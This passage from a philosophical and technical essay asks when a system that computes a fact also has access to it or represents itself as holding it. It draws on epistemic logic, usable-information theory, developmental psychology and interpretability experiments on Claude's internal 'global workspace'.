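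Kubono and Tojo keep half of the definition. Explicit knowledge still requires implicit knowledge and awareness, but those two no longer guarantee it. The extra requirement comes from a second way in which possible worlds can look alike to an agent. Two worlds that differ only in matters of which she is unaware are the same from her point of view. The example needs three worlds:

| World | Intermediate result | Angle *x* is 30 degrees |
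|---|---|---|
| *w* (the actual world) | true | true |
| *v* | false | true |
| *u* | not needed for the argument | false |

The second student can't distinguish *w* from *v*, because the two differ only in the intermediate result. Neither student's information distinguishes *v* from *u*. The second student therefore can't rule out *u*, where the angle isn't 30 degrees, so she doesn't explicitly know that it is. The first student is aware of the intermediate result, so she can distinguish *w* from *v* and does know the answer. In *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, Giordani also rejects the idea that explicit belief is just implicit belief accompanied by awareness.

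The new logic explains the second student's failure by what is missing from her reasoning. The logic doesn't cover the factors of the serial number. Kubono and Tojo set aside cases like a chess player who knows all the rules but misses a checkmate because there are too many moves to search. Factoring a large number is a similar problem, because the vault program could be aware of every rule of arithmetic and still not have time to find the factors.

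### Having a procedure that returns the answer

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, deal with limited computation directly. They divide an agent's local state into an algorithm *A* and the remaining data, *ℓ*. Given a sentence *p* and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of *p* when

*A*(*p*, *ℓ*) = "Yes".

"No" means that the agent doesn't know *p*, not that *p* is false, and "?" means that the agent couldn't work out whether it knows *p*. The definition allows an algorithm that returns "Yes" to everything, so Halpern and colleagues also define a *sound* algorithm, which returns "Yes" only if the agent implicitly knows *p* and "No" only if it doesn't.

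Suppose the vault program's data include the serial number, and its algorithm looks for factors by trying every prime up to a million. When the owner asks whether the smaller factor ends in 3, the algorithm finds no factor and returns "?". The program has implicit but not algorithmic knowledge of the answer. If the jeweller had stored the two factors alongside the serial number, the algorithm could check them with one multiplication and return "Yes".

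This gives awareness a clearer meaning. Halpern and colleagues suggest counting an agent as aware of *p* when its algorithm returns "Yes" or "No". If the algorithm is sound, algorithmic knowledge is exactly implicit knowledge plus awareness, as in Fagin and Halpern's definition. But here we find out what is in the awareness set by running the algorithm.

Levesque's logic can supply such an algorithm. To answer a question, a knowledge base can test whether explicitly believing the sentences it has been given guarantees explicitly believing the answer. If the sentences have a suitable form, the test takes polynomial time, so the number of steps doesn't grow exponentially as the sentences get longer. The knowledge base returns "Yes" if the test succeeds and "?" if it fails. A "Yes" is never wrong, but the test misses some true consequences.

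It matters that the algorithm belongs to the agent. If one program always prints "Yes" and another always prints "No", one of them gives the right answer about the smaller factor. The vault program could easily run either, but this doesn't give it a way to find the answer, because it can't tell which one to run. Halpern and colleagues therefore make the algorithm part of the agent's local state.

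They also argue that engineers often mean algorithmic knowledge when they say "knows". A designer might say that computer A should stop sending a message once it knows that computer B has received it. In practice, A waits for an acknowledgement from B. Before that arrives, A may receive a message that a third computer could only have sent if B already had A's message. A then has enough information to stop, but it normally doesn't check for such clues, and its designer would not call the program faulty.

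The definition's main weakness is that someone still has to decide how long the algorithm may run. Halpern and colleagues require it to finish within one round, a unit of time that the modeller chooses to suit the application. With the same data, a program might therefore know the factors of a 60-digit number if a round lasts a week but not if it lasts a second.

### Usable information

Machine-learning researchers have a way to measure access in degrees. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a problem with ordinary information theory. An army that intercepts an enemy's encrypted messages has a great deal of information about the enemy's plans in the standard sense, because unlimited computation would reveal them, but the army can't use that information if it can't break the code.

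Their remedy is to measure information relative to a class of readers, *V*. Each reader *f* in the class looks at some data *Z* and assigns probabilities to the possible values of *Y*. Let *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*) be the lowest average value of −log₂ *f*[*Z*](*Y*) that readers in *V* can reach or approach, where *f*[*Z*](*Y*) is the probability that the reader gave to what turned out to be the true value. This average is a penalty. It is 0 for a reader that is always certain and right, and 1 bit for a reader that gives a probability of one half to each side of a fair coin. Let *H*ᵥ(*Y*) be the lowest penalty for readers that don't see *Z*. The usable information is the amount by which seeing *Z* reduces the penalty:

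*I*ᵥ(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*)

If *V* contains every possible reader, this is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure. With a smaller class it can be much less.

To see how large the difference can be, suppose that a programmer doesn't want burglars to read D out of the vault program's memory. Assume that the diamond is present in half of all runs, so that D is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The program draws a random key bit, R, and computes S = D XOR R, which is 1 if D and R differ and 0 if they are the same. It then stores S and R side by side and erases D. The four equally likely cases are:

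| D (erased) | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither S nor R alone gives any information about D, but together they determine it. The mutual information between the stored pair and D is therefore 1 bit, the maximum possible.

A linear reader, such as a simple linear probe, computes a score *a*S + *b*R + *c* and turns it into a probability that D was 1, with higher scores giving higher probabilities and a score of 0 giving one half. The scores are *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* in the two cases where D was 1, and *c* and *a* + *b* + *c* in the two cases where it was 0. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c*, so the average score is the same when D was 1 as when it was 0, whatever weights the reader uses. With the standard logistic formula for turning scores into probabilities, the penalty rises faster and faster as a score moves in the wrong direction,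 so varying the scores can't lower the average penalty. A linear reader therefore does best by giving a probability of one half every time, for a penalty of 1 bit. It would have the same penalty without seeing S and R, so its usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A reader that can compute XOR recovers D exactly, because S XOR R = D. Its penalty is 0, so its usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The two readers read the same registers and differ only in one small operation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can contain a lot of information about something, but little usable information, if it encodes it in a highly nonlinear form.

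If a routine in the vault program computes S XOR R and writes the result to a new register, a linear reader of that register gets the full bit. Computation can increase usable information in this way, but not mutual information, because processing data can't add information about the world. Xu and colleagues make the same point about decryption, which makes a message's contents available without adding to them. A system can therefore gain access to a fact by computing, without new evidence from its sensors.

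The measure also fits the factoring example if we consider many vaults with different serial numbers. Multiplying two primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to reverse the process, so the factors contain far more usable information about the serial number than the serial number does about the factors. With a single fixed serial number the measure breaks down, because *V* might contain a reader with the right factors already written into it, which would give the right answer without working it out, like the program that always prints "Yes".

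Researchers can estimate usable information from examples, whereas mutual information is difficult to estimate when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of estimates of usable information, and for many classes of reader this limit halves when the number of examples quadruples.

Usable information is an average, however, so a reader that does well on average can do badly in a particular case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which is negative when a model would have done better to ignore its input. Suppose a reader of the original, unscrambled D assigns a 99% probability to the diamond being present when D is 1, and 50% when it can't see D. If a thief has replaced the diamond with a lead copy, D is 1 but the diamond is gone. The reader then assigns the truth a probability of 1%, compared with 50%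 without D, so the value for that case is log₂ 0.01 − log₂ 0.5, or about −5.6 bits.

### Whose access counts

All these definitions make access depend on something that can vary. Whether the scrambled register is transparent depends on the reader. Block acknowledges that access "comes in various degrees and kinds", and says he chose a notion that excludes blindsight patients' guesses mainly because his argument needed one. Stich also treats the isolation of subdoxastic states as a matter of degree.

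A critic can therefore ask where knowledge begins. If every possible reader counts, even encrypted information is known, which is what logicians call implicit knowledge. Counting only the lock as a reader gives the view that computing the fact is enough. The demand for access seems uninformative until someone chooses which readers count, and different people may choose differently.

The best reply is that the only readers that count are the system's own later processes. Halpern and colleagues' requirement that the agent have the algorithm in its local state rests on the same idea. A technician who decodes S and R with a powerful computer doesn't give the vault program access to D, and a researcher whose probe reads a fact from a language model's activations doesn't give the model access to that fact. If the program's planner can compute XOR, the scrambled reading is accessible to the planner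 even though a linear probe finds nothing. What the system's own processes can read doesn't depend on the abilities of whoever is studying it.

This reply removes much of the arbitrariness, but the lock is also one of the program's own later processes. The defender has to add that knowledge must be available to a wide range of processes, including those for reasoning and reporting. No particular number of processes marks the boundary, and I don't expect anyone to find one, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. Naming the process and the time allowed is usually more informative, as in "the planner can use D within a second, and the reporting routine can't use it at all". People can agree on that even if they disagree about whether the program knows.

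Facts that become available only when someone asks pose a harder problem. Kubono and Tojo describe a woman reading a cookbook who knows the color of her smartphone but isn't thinking about it. They call this knowledge merely implicit until something draws her attention to it. Stich would say that she believed it all along and that asking her only brings it to mind. The definition of "accessible" as what a system *can* report and use agrees with Stich. But he treats the men in Hess's experiment differently. If someone asked them about the girl's pupils, some might notice the difference, and he thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief.

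Stich's reason suggests a test. Suppose one of Hess's subjects notices that the girl's earlobes are also larger in the retouched photograph. If he already believed that her pupils were larger, he could conclude that several of her features were larger. He probably won't, unless something makes him aware of the pupils. A tester can likewise set an AI system a task that requires a fact without mentioning it. If the system succeeds, the fact was probably available before anyone asked about it, though the system might have worked it out during the task.

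If developers train a system further until it can report a fact that it previously only acted on, they may have added a reader, just as the programmer did by connecting D to the reporting routine. If so, the system's new answers show that the information was already present, but not that the system had access to it before the training.

A system can have access to a fact in every sense described here without representing that it does. Halpern and colleagues show that an agent with algorithmic knowledge of *p* always implicitly knows that it has this knowledge, because the algorithm and the data are both part of its local state. But its algorithm may still return "?" when asked whether the agent has algorithmic knowledge of *p*. Stich describes a similar gap in small children, who can agree with a statement they believe but often can't answer "Do you believe that?"

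## The view that the system must also represent that it holds the fact

The most demanding view of knowledge requires that one also represent oneself as holding the fact. A small child who agrees that it is raining, but can't say whether she believes it, doesn't meet this requirement. Few people defend this as an account of all knowledge, since it would mean that most animals and many small children know nothing. Psychologists and philosophers more often treat self-representation as a requirement for conscious knowledge, or for fully explicit knowledge, and they disagree about where self-representation begins.

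### Redescribing what one can already do

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith studied how children progress from using language correctly to being able to talk about it. In *From meta-processes to conscious access* (1986), she proposed that a child's knowledge is at first contained in procedures that run only as a whole, so the child can't access their parts. Once the child has mastered a procedure, the mind makes a second copy in which the parts are separate and can be related to parts of other procedures. Karmiloff-Smith called this *representational redescription*. The original procedure can still run. The new copy is not yet conscious, and the child can put the knowledge into words only after further redescription.

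The French word *un* can mean either "a" or "one". In *Representational redescription*, McClelland (2021) retells Karmiloff-Smith's example of a child who first says *un mouchoir* correctly for both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief". Later she starts saying *un de mouchoir* for "one handkerchief". This is a mistake, but it suggests that she now separates the two uses of the word. Later still she drops the extra *de* and talks as she did at first, but from different representations, which she may be able to reflect on. Karmiloff-Smith argued that success drives this process, because the child reorganises something that already works.

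Most of these steps lie between computing a fact and having access to it. A child who can explain the two uses of *un* has access to a fact about French, but she needn't represent that she holds it. Similarly, a redescribed procedure describes how to do something without recording that someone knows how. So although Karmiloff-Smith wrote about "meta-processes", her theory mostly concerns how a system reaches the second level.

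She later applied the theory to neural networks with the philosopher Andy Clark. Dennett (1993), in *Learning & Labeling*, quotes their idea of a mind that "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented". Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that the networks of the time couldn't do this. One of their examples was McClelland's network, which learned to predict which side of a balance would go down. Like children, it first used only the number of weights and later also their distance from the middle, but what it had learned stayed implicit in its connections.

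McClelland came to agree, and describes a partial remedy by his former student Andrew Lampinen. In Lampinen's system, a pattern of activity sets the connection strengths of a network that plays a game. Another network learns to transform this pattern so that a winning strategy becomes a losing one, and can then do the same for games where it was never trained to make this change. But Lampinen arranged the transformation himself, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that children redescribe their knowledge unprompted.

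Carassa and Tirassa object that the theory is really about how a system uses its knowledge, not how it represents that knowledge. The vault program partly supports this objection, because connecting D to the planner gives the planner access to D without a new copy. But a new copy is useful when the other routines can't read the old form, as with the scrambled registers S and R.

### From "butter" to "I know that it was 'butter'"

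Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, distinguish the second and third levels more directly. The sentence "I know that this is a cat" mentions a content (this is a cat), an attitude (knowing) and a holder of the attitude (I). A mind can represent the content alone, in which case it treats "this is a cat" as true without representing that it does so.

Suppose an experimenter shows someone the word "butter" very briefly. In a simplified version of Dienes and Perner's scheme, her mind might represent:

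1. only the property, *butter*. She is then more likely to mention butter when someone asks her to list dairy products. She can't say which word appeared, except by guessing, because she has no representation of any word having appeared.
2. the fact that the word on the screen was "butter". She can now answer a question about the screen.
3. the attitude as well: there is knowledge that the word was "butter".
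4. the holder too: *I* know that the word was "butter".

Within a single representation, each step requires the ones before it, so nobody can represent that they know a particular fact without representing the fact. In the vault program where only K reaches the reporting routine, K represents that there is a reading on the diamond but not what the reading is, so the program is not an exception.

The third level begins when the system represents its attitude toward the fact. According to Dienes and Perner, to represent knowing in full, a system must represent four things about its representation of the fact: that it has the representation, that the representation is accurate, that it treats the representation as accurate, and that a reliable process produced it. K covers only the first, so self-attribution also comes in degrees, and K is close to the minimum.

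An experimenter can test for the difference by changing the wording of a question. "What was the word on the screen?" is about the screen, while "What was the word that you just saw?" is also about the viewer's own seeing. As the experimenter covers the word sooner, people usually start to say that they saw nothing while their guesses about the word are still better than chance. These correct guesses are hard to interpret because, as Dienes and Perner point out, a cooperative person may say the first word that comes to mind, and representing the bare property *butter* is enough for that.

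Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) complain that Dienes and Perner's theory leaves implicit knowledge with no effects, because whenever some knowledge influences behaviour, Dienes and Perner credit the person with a representation just explicit enough to explain the influence. This is a reasonable complaint about their use of "implicit", but it doesn't affect the distinction between representing a fact and representing that one knows it.

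### Higher-order thoughts and self-monitoring

The philosopher David Rosenthal puts the boundary of consciousness in roughly the same place. In his theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a *higher-order thought*, a thought that she is in that state, and did not reach that thought by conscious inference. If a researcher tells a blindsight patient that his guesses are nearly all correct, the patient may infer that he must be seeing the lines somehow, but this doesn't make his seeing conscious. A vault routine that detected the doors bolting and inferred that D must be 0 would be in a similar position.

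Peter Carruthers, another philosopher, sets a weaker requirement. In the version of his theory that Dienes and Perner use, the person only needs to be *able* to form the higher-order thought. This is more realistic, since people rarely think "I know that" about everything they know. It also brings the third level much closer to the second, because anyone who has the concept of knowing and represents something as a fact can usually think that they know it.

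Dehaene and colleagues separate the levels by function, calling the broadcasting of information C1, or global availability, and the system's monitoring of its own processing C2. They think either can occur without the other. People may be able to report what they saw but be poor judges of how reliable their reports are, and their brains may register errors that they can't report.

In 2017, Dehaene and colleagues thought machines were still mostly doing what the human brain does unconsciously. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, meets the criterion for C1 and shows preliminary signs of C2. When researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, its J-space held 9 and then 7. This is a sign of C1 because the model held the numbers ready for use without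 writing them down.

The signs of C2 are weaker. Dehaene and Naccache cite unspoken assessments in the J-space, including reflections on the model's own honesty. Some of their examples concern the world more than the model. When the model read fabricated search results, the J-space contained "fake" and "fraud", but these words describe the results. The word "damn", which appeared after the model failed to suppress something it was told to suppress, is better evidence because it may register the model's own error. Dehaene and Naccache also want to know whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence and the boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. They add that the workspace exists before Claude is trained as an assistant, but that self-monitoring doesn't seem to. If so, the model has C1 without C2 before that training.

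### What a record of one's knowledge is good for

Suppose a quizmaster gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away 3 for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". A system has the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would get the other 40 wrong. If it answers everything, it scores 60 − (3 × 40) = −60. If it always says "I don't know", it scores 0. If it can tell which answers it has, it scores 60. It has the same 60 facts in each case, so the difference comes entirely from knowing when to withhold an answer.

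Seeking help depends on the same ability. For example, the planner uses K to decide whether to send a guard to look. If K is wrongly 0, the guard makes a pointless trip, and if K is wrongly 1, nobody goes.

Dienes and Perner add an argument about self-control. Three-year-olds who have learned to sort cards by colour tend to continue after an experimenter tells them to sort by shape, even though they can state the new rule. Dienes and Perner argue that to overrule the habit, a child's mind must pick out the new rule by its content and mark it as something she wants to follow, which means representing an attitude. But that attitude is wanting, not knowing. The children may also have only partial access to the rule, since they can report it but can't apply it.

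Lying clearly requires the third level only when the lie is about what the speaker knows. Someone who says that the diamond is safe when she believes it is gone needs a belief about the diamond and an intention to mislead her listener, but she doesn't obviously need a belief about her own belief. To say "I have no idea where it is" knowing that this is false, she must represent herself as having an idea. The vault program whose filter replaced answers with "no data" gave a false reply of this kind, but it didn't lie knowingly because nothing in the filter represented that the program had the data.

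### Does whoever knows also know that they know?

These abilities all depend on records of particular facts, whereas KK is a general principle about knowledge. Neither guarantees the other, since the lock-only program keeps no records but automatically satisfies KK under the logicians' definition. A program could also keep a record for one register and none for the rest.

Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded modern epistemic logic, accepted KK on a reading that requires no record. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) explains that, on this reading, "she knows *p*" means that she could come to know *p* on the basis of what she currently knows. KK then implies only that she could also come to know that she knows *p*, so a child who has never thought about knowledge is not a counterexample. Hintikka rejected negative introspection, which can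 fail when someone has a false belief. A guard who mistakes the lead copy for the diamond doesn't know that the diamond is there, but he may be sure that he does, and reflection won't correct him.

Timothy Williamson argues that KK fails even for someone who draws every relevant conclusion. Suppose a guard looks at a tree that is 15 metres tall. He can see that it isn't 5 metres tall, but he can't distinguish by eye between heights 10 centimetres apart. The argument goes as follows:

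1. If the tree were 5.1 metres tall, the guard wouldn't know that it isn't 5.0 metres tall. The same goes for any other two heights 10 centimetres apart, and the guard knows this about his eyesight.
2. He knows that the tree isn't 5.0 metres tall.
3. By KK, he knows that he knows this.
4. From steps 1 and 3, he can work out that the tree isn't 5.1 metres tall, so he knows that too.
5. By repeating steps 3 and 4, he comes to know that it isn't 5.2 metres tall, then that it isn't 5.3, and so on. After 100 rounds he knows that it isn't 15.0 metres tall.

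But the tree *is* 15 metres tall, and nobody can know something false. Williamson concludes that we should reject KK, because the other assumptions seem more secure.

KK fails in a simple model. Suppose the guard always knows the height only to within 2 metres. If the tree is 15 metres tall, he knows that it is between 13 and 17 metres, so he knows that it is over 12. But for all he knows, it is 13 metres tall. If it were, he would know only that it is between 11 and 15 metres, not that it is over 12. So he knows that the tree is over 12 metres tall but doesn't know that he knows it. He does know that he knows it is over 10 metres. Each further "he knows that" widens the margin of error by another 2 metres.

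Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré reply that the argument fails to distinguish two ways of knowing. The limit in step 1 applies to what the guard knows *by looking*. He knows by looking that the tree isn't 5.0 metres tall, and he knows by reflection that he knows this by looking. He can then infer that it isn't 5.1 metres tall, but because he knows this by inference and not by looking, he can't use the limit on his eyesight to repeat the argument from there. The argument stops after one round, and he can keep a version of KK for reflection on what he sees.

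Williamson could answer that people are also inexact judges of what they can see. That is plausible for people, but a machine might read some of its own states exactly. K, for example, can register whether D is blank with no margin for error, however crude the scale is, though this does not show that the scale is reliable. Williamson's argument therefore casts much more doubt on "I know that the diamond is there" than on "I have a reading on the diamond".

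### When a system can describe its own knowledge

K can describe only D. A system with a richer language might form sentences about its own knowledge that refer to themselves, and Ahrenbach shows that standard logics of knowledge then become inconsistent. The source of the trouble is a theorem about mathematical proof that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Writing → for "if … then", its counterpart for knowledge is:

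if Know(Know(*p*) → *p*), then Know(*p*).

A system that knows "if I know *p*, then *p* is true" must already know *p*. The proof uses a sentence *L* equivalent to Know(*L*) → *p*. It also assumes that the system knows whatever the logic can prove, that it knows whatever follows by a single "if … then" step from things it knows, and that when it knows something, it knows that it knows it (KK).

1. Suppose the system knows that Know(*p*) → *p*.
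2. Set that aside for a moment, and imagine that the system knows *L*. Since *L* is equivalent to Know(*L*) → *p*, the system knows that as well.
3. By KK, it also knows that it knows *L*. Combining this with step 2, it knows *p*.
4. So Know(*L*) → Know(*p*). Steps 2 and 3 used only the logic, so the system knows this.
5. From steps 1 and 4, it knows that Know(*L*) → *p*.
6. This is equivalent to *L*, so the system knows *L*.
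7. By step 4, it knows *p*.

Knowledge is *factive*, meaning that whatever anyone knows is true. Know(*p*) → *p* therefore holds for every *p*, and the system knows this because it is part of the logic. By Löb's theorem, the system then knows every *p*, including that the diamond is glass and that it isn't. Since whatever it knows is true, the logic is inconsistent. Ahrenbach finds the same fault in Hintikka's logic and in S5. The standard logic of belief has a similar fault, because an agent that believes its own beliefs are consistent ends up believing a contradiction.

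Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop KK and the corresponding principle for belief. He replaces KK with a much weaker principle, that an agent who knows *p* can't rule out that it knows *p*. This blocks step 3, and therefore this proof of Löb's theorem.

Dropping KK doesn't free factive knowledge from contradiction, because a shorter contradiction can be derived without KK. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind in 1960. Let *G* be a sentence equivalent to "The system doesn't know *G*".

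1. If the system knew *G*, then *G* would be true, and so the system wouldn't know *G*. Therefore it doesn't know *G*.
2. *G* is equivalent to exactly that, so *G* is true.
3. We have now proved *G* using only the logic, so the system knows *G*. This contradicts step 1.

Ahrenbach's logic keeps factivity and the assumption that agents know whatever the logic can prove, so the contradiction affects it too if its language contains *G*. Something else has to go, and each option has a cost:

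- We could give up factivity as a general principle. Provability logic does without it, and programs that can read each other's source code can even use Löb's theorem to cooperate. Ahrenbach thinks that giving it up for *knowledge* would need a robust philosophical defence.
- We could deny that a system knows everything its logic can prove about its own knowledge. This is realistic, but we would have to say which theorems it doesn't know.
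- We could forbid the self-referring sentences, for example by numbering uses of "know" and allowing each to apply only to sentences with lower numbers. Ahrenbach objects that people can understand and reason about such sentences.

The logic of global states avoids the contradiction because no fact in its tables can behave like *G*. The vault program can't tell the states *s*₁ and *s*₂ apart. If *G* were true in both, the program would know *G*, so *G* would be false. If *G* were false in either, the program wouldn't know *G*, so *G* would be true in both. The self-recording program avoids the contradiction more simply, because K can't express anything about K. So the contradiction comes from combining a rich language with sweeping principles about knowledge, and a system can represent that it holds particular facts without having either.

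Rathke (2026) describes another limit in *Knowing that you do not know everything*. He argues that an agent can't know whether she knows everything if her knowledge is always true and she knows whatever follows from each thing she knows. The theorem behind this seems weaker than that claim. Rathke proves that she can't know that she fails to know the trivial fact that some state of the world obtains. Such an agent knows this fact if she knows anything at all, so on the usual reading of the symbols, he has shown only that she can't know that she knows nothing. A system can still record particular gaps in its knowledge, as K does when D is blank.

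### Answering by looking outward

Perhaps a system can find out what it believes without inspecting itself. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that we answer "Do you think there will be a third world war?" by considering the state of the world, as we would to answer "Will there be a third world war?" Alex Byrne turned this observation into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe *p*. Anyone who follows the rule must first take *p* to be true, which is to believe it, so the resulting belief about oneself is correct even when *p* is false. Dienes and Perner borrow a similar step from Robert Gordon, who described how people move from "X is a fact" to "I know that X".

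On this *transparency* account, the third level doesn't require a standing record or an inner scanner, and a system can produce self-attributions from the second level whenever it needs them. The account still includes a third level, because following the rule produces a belief about a belief, which is a meta-representation. Following the rule also requires a concept of belief. Some small children can't answer "Do you believe that?", possibly because they lack this concept.

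There are also several things that the rule can't do:

- It gives no way to conclude "I don't know". If someone asks whether the number of trees in Canada is odd, there is no *p* to start from. A system has to register that its search found nothing, and that is a fact about the system, not about trees.
- It works for belief but not for knowledge. With the lead copy on the pedestal, a program that went from "the diamond is there" to "I know that the diamond is there" would be wrong.
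- It can't explain how someone with a name on the tip of her tongue can rightly say that she knows it before she can produce it.
- It may create the belief that it reports. Someone who works out that 17 × 23 = 391 when asked whether she believes it hasn't discovered what she believed beforehand.

Transparency therefore makes a separate mechanism unnecessary for many positive answers, but not for recognising ignorance or for deciding in advance whether a search is worthwhile. Researchers can test whether a system's claims to know something come only from considering the matter itself. If they do, blocking the system's access to a fact should also stop it from claiming to know that fact. A system that still makes the claim probably relies on something else, such as a separate record.

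### Does the record need a record of its own?

If knowing that the diamond is there required knowing that one knows it, this second piece of knowledge would require a third, and so on without end. A program has only finitely many registers, so on this view no program could know anything.

The usual solution is to require only that the system *represent* that it holds the fact, not that it *know* this. K has to depend on D in the right way, but the system doesn't have to keep a record of K. Rosenthal takes the same approach to consciousness. On his view, a higher-order thought makes another state conscious without being conscious itself, and it becomes conscious only if the person has a further thought about it. Carruthers's weaker requirement also helps, because a system can have the ability to form a long series of thoughts about its own knowledge without storing any of them, just as a calculator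 can add 1 to any number on its display without storing all the results.

An opponent might wonder why D needs a record if K can do its job without one. D doesn't need one to bolt the doors or to answer a question about the diamond, but the record is useful for other jobs, such as sending a guard when there is no reading. This is a good answer if self-representation is a condition for those abilities, but a weaker one if it is meant to be a condition for knowing anything at all, because the program would then know that the diamond is there only by means of a register that it knows nothing about. A defender could accept that consequence, since people also see by means of brain processes that they know nothing about. She would still have to explain why a child who agrees that it is raining and fetches her umbrella doesn't know that it is raining.

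## Do language models compute facts they cannot access?

The owner of the vault can find out which routines have access to D by reading the program's code. Nobody can read a language model that way, and asking it questions gives only limited evidence, because a model that answers wrongly may lack the fact or may hold it in a form it can't use in its answers. To separate these cases, researchers have to identify the part of the activations that feeds the model's reports and reasoning, and then check whether the model also acts on facts missing from that part.

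*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides the main evidence. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues borrowed a theory of the brain that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In his theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for example for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Most of what a processor works out stays inside it, but a little enters a shared *global workspace* that all the other processors can read. This is the information that a person can talk about, hold in mind and reason from. The workspace can hold very little at a time, so information competes to enter it.

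In the vault program, a workspace would be a small shared register that every routine reads and that holds only a few values at once. The lock could still be wired directly to D, so it would bolt the doors whether or not D's value was in the register. The planner and the reporting routine would need the value to be there.

A language model has no obviously separate processors, and information flows through its layers in only one direction, whereas the brain's workspace depends on loops. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. In one, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors distinguish three increasingly strong claims: that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning, that these form a unified stream, and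 that the stream has the structure Baars described. They find strong evidence only for the first. That claim is enough for asking which facts a model can access, because accessible facts don't all have to use the same machinery.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later, across many different contexts. A change to the stream at layer *n* and position *t* passes through the remaining layers and alters the stream at the last layer, both at that position and at later ones. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives how much each number at the last layer changes per unit of change in each number at layer *n*.

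The *Jacobian lens* uses an average of these matrices. If *z*(*t*′) is the last layer's stream at position *t*′, then

*J*ₙ = average of ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₙ(*t*)

where the average covers a thousand samples of text, every position *t* in them, and every *t*′ from *t* onwards. To read an activation, the researchers compute

lens(*h*ₙ) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J*ₙ*h*ₙ))

Here "norm" is a rescaling step, and *U* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final stream into a score for every token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model say.

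Averaging over many contexts is meant to keep only the directions that lead to a particular word wherever they occur. This matters because almost any fact can influence the next token in some text. For example, the length of a line affects how likely a line break is.

At each layer, the lens gives every token its own direction, called its *J-lens vector*. There are more tokens than numbers in the stream, so one could build any activation from enough of these vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space part of an activation as the closest approximation that adds up only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. This part accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The readings make sense only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones show little except the next token.

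### Swapping two concepts

A word in the lens might be only a trace that nothing in the model uses. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swap two concepts during a run. Suppose the stream had just three numbers, with the vector for "spider" along the first and the vector for "ant" along the second. The activation (3, 0.5, 7) then contains a lot of "spider" and a little "ant". Swapping the first two numbers gives (0.5, 3, 7) and leaves the 7, which stands for everything else, unchanged.

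Real J-lens vectors aren't at right angles, so the general method takes more work. Let *V* be the matrix whose columns are the two vectors. Its pseudoinverse, *V*⁺, finds the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to *h*. If *c* = *V*⁺*h* is this pair of amounts, and *c*′ is the same pair in the opposite order, the edited activation is

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(*c*′ − *c*)

Claude completes the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but the lens shows it at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the stream with "ant", the answer changed to 6. The later layers must therefore use this part of the stream to work out the number of legs.

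### Wrapping lines without a count

Text often has a line break after roughly the same number of characters, and a model that continues such text has to track how full the current line is. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages of this kind with one of three tasks: continue the passage, say how many characters a line has, or give the first letter of that number. They then repeated each task while swapping every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties, at every position in the text. One passage gave these results:

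| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | none | line breaks in about the right place | line breaks in the same place |
| State the number of characters | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the number | at more than 20 positions | F | S |

An exact substitution would have produced 66, but the readings are often approximate. In a similar task with a line of 40 characters, the lens showed 39, 41 and 43 as well as 40. In the first-letter task, the model never writes a number, yet numbers appear in the lens at more positions than when the model has to state one. This fits the idea of a workspace, because the model has to hold the number while it computes its spelling.

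The pattern held across 11 passages. Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. The count was almost never in the J-space while the model continued the text, but it was there during the other two tasks. The swap reliably changed the answers to the two questions and did not change the line breaks.

During the first task the model still has the length in some form, or it couldn't break the lines in the right places. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier research showing that language models count the characters in a line because this helps them predict where the line ends. So the model computes the length in the first task and uses it much as the lock uses D.

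### Does a fact that surfaces on request count as inaccessible?

Claude can say how long the line is when asked, so the length seems to be accessible all along. If so, the experiment shows only that a model can use a fact without drawing on its ability to report it, not that the model lacks that ability. Similarly, a person can walk downstairs without counting the steps, even though they could count them.

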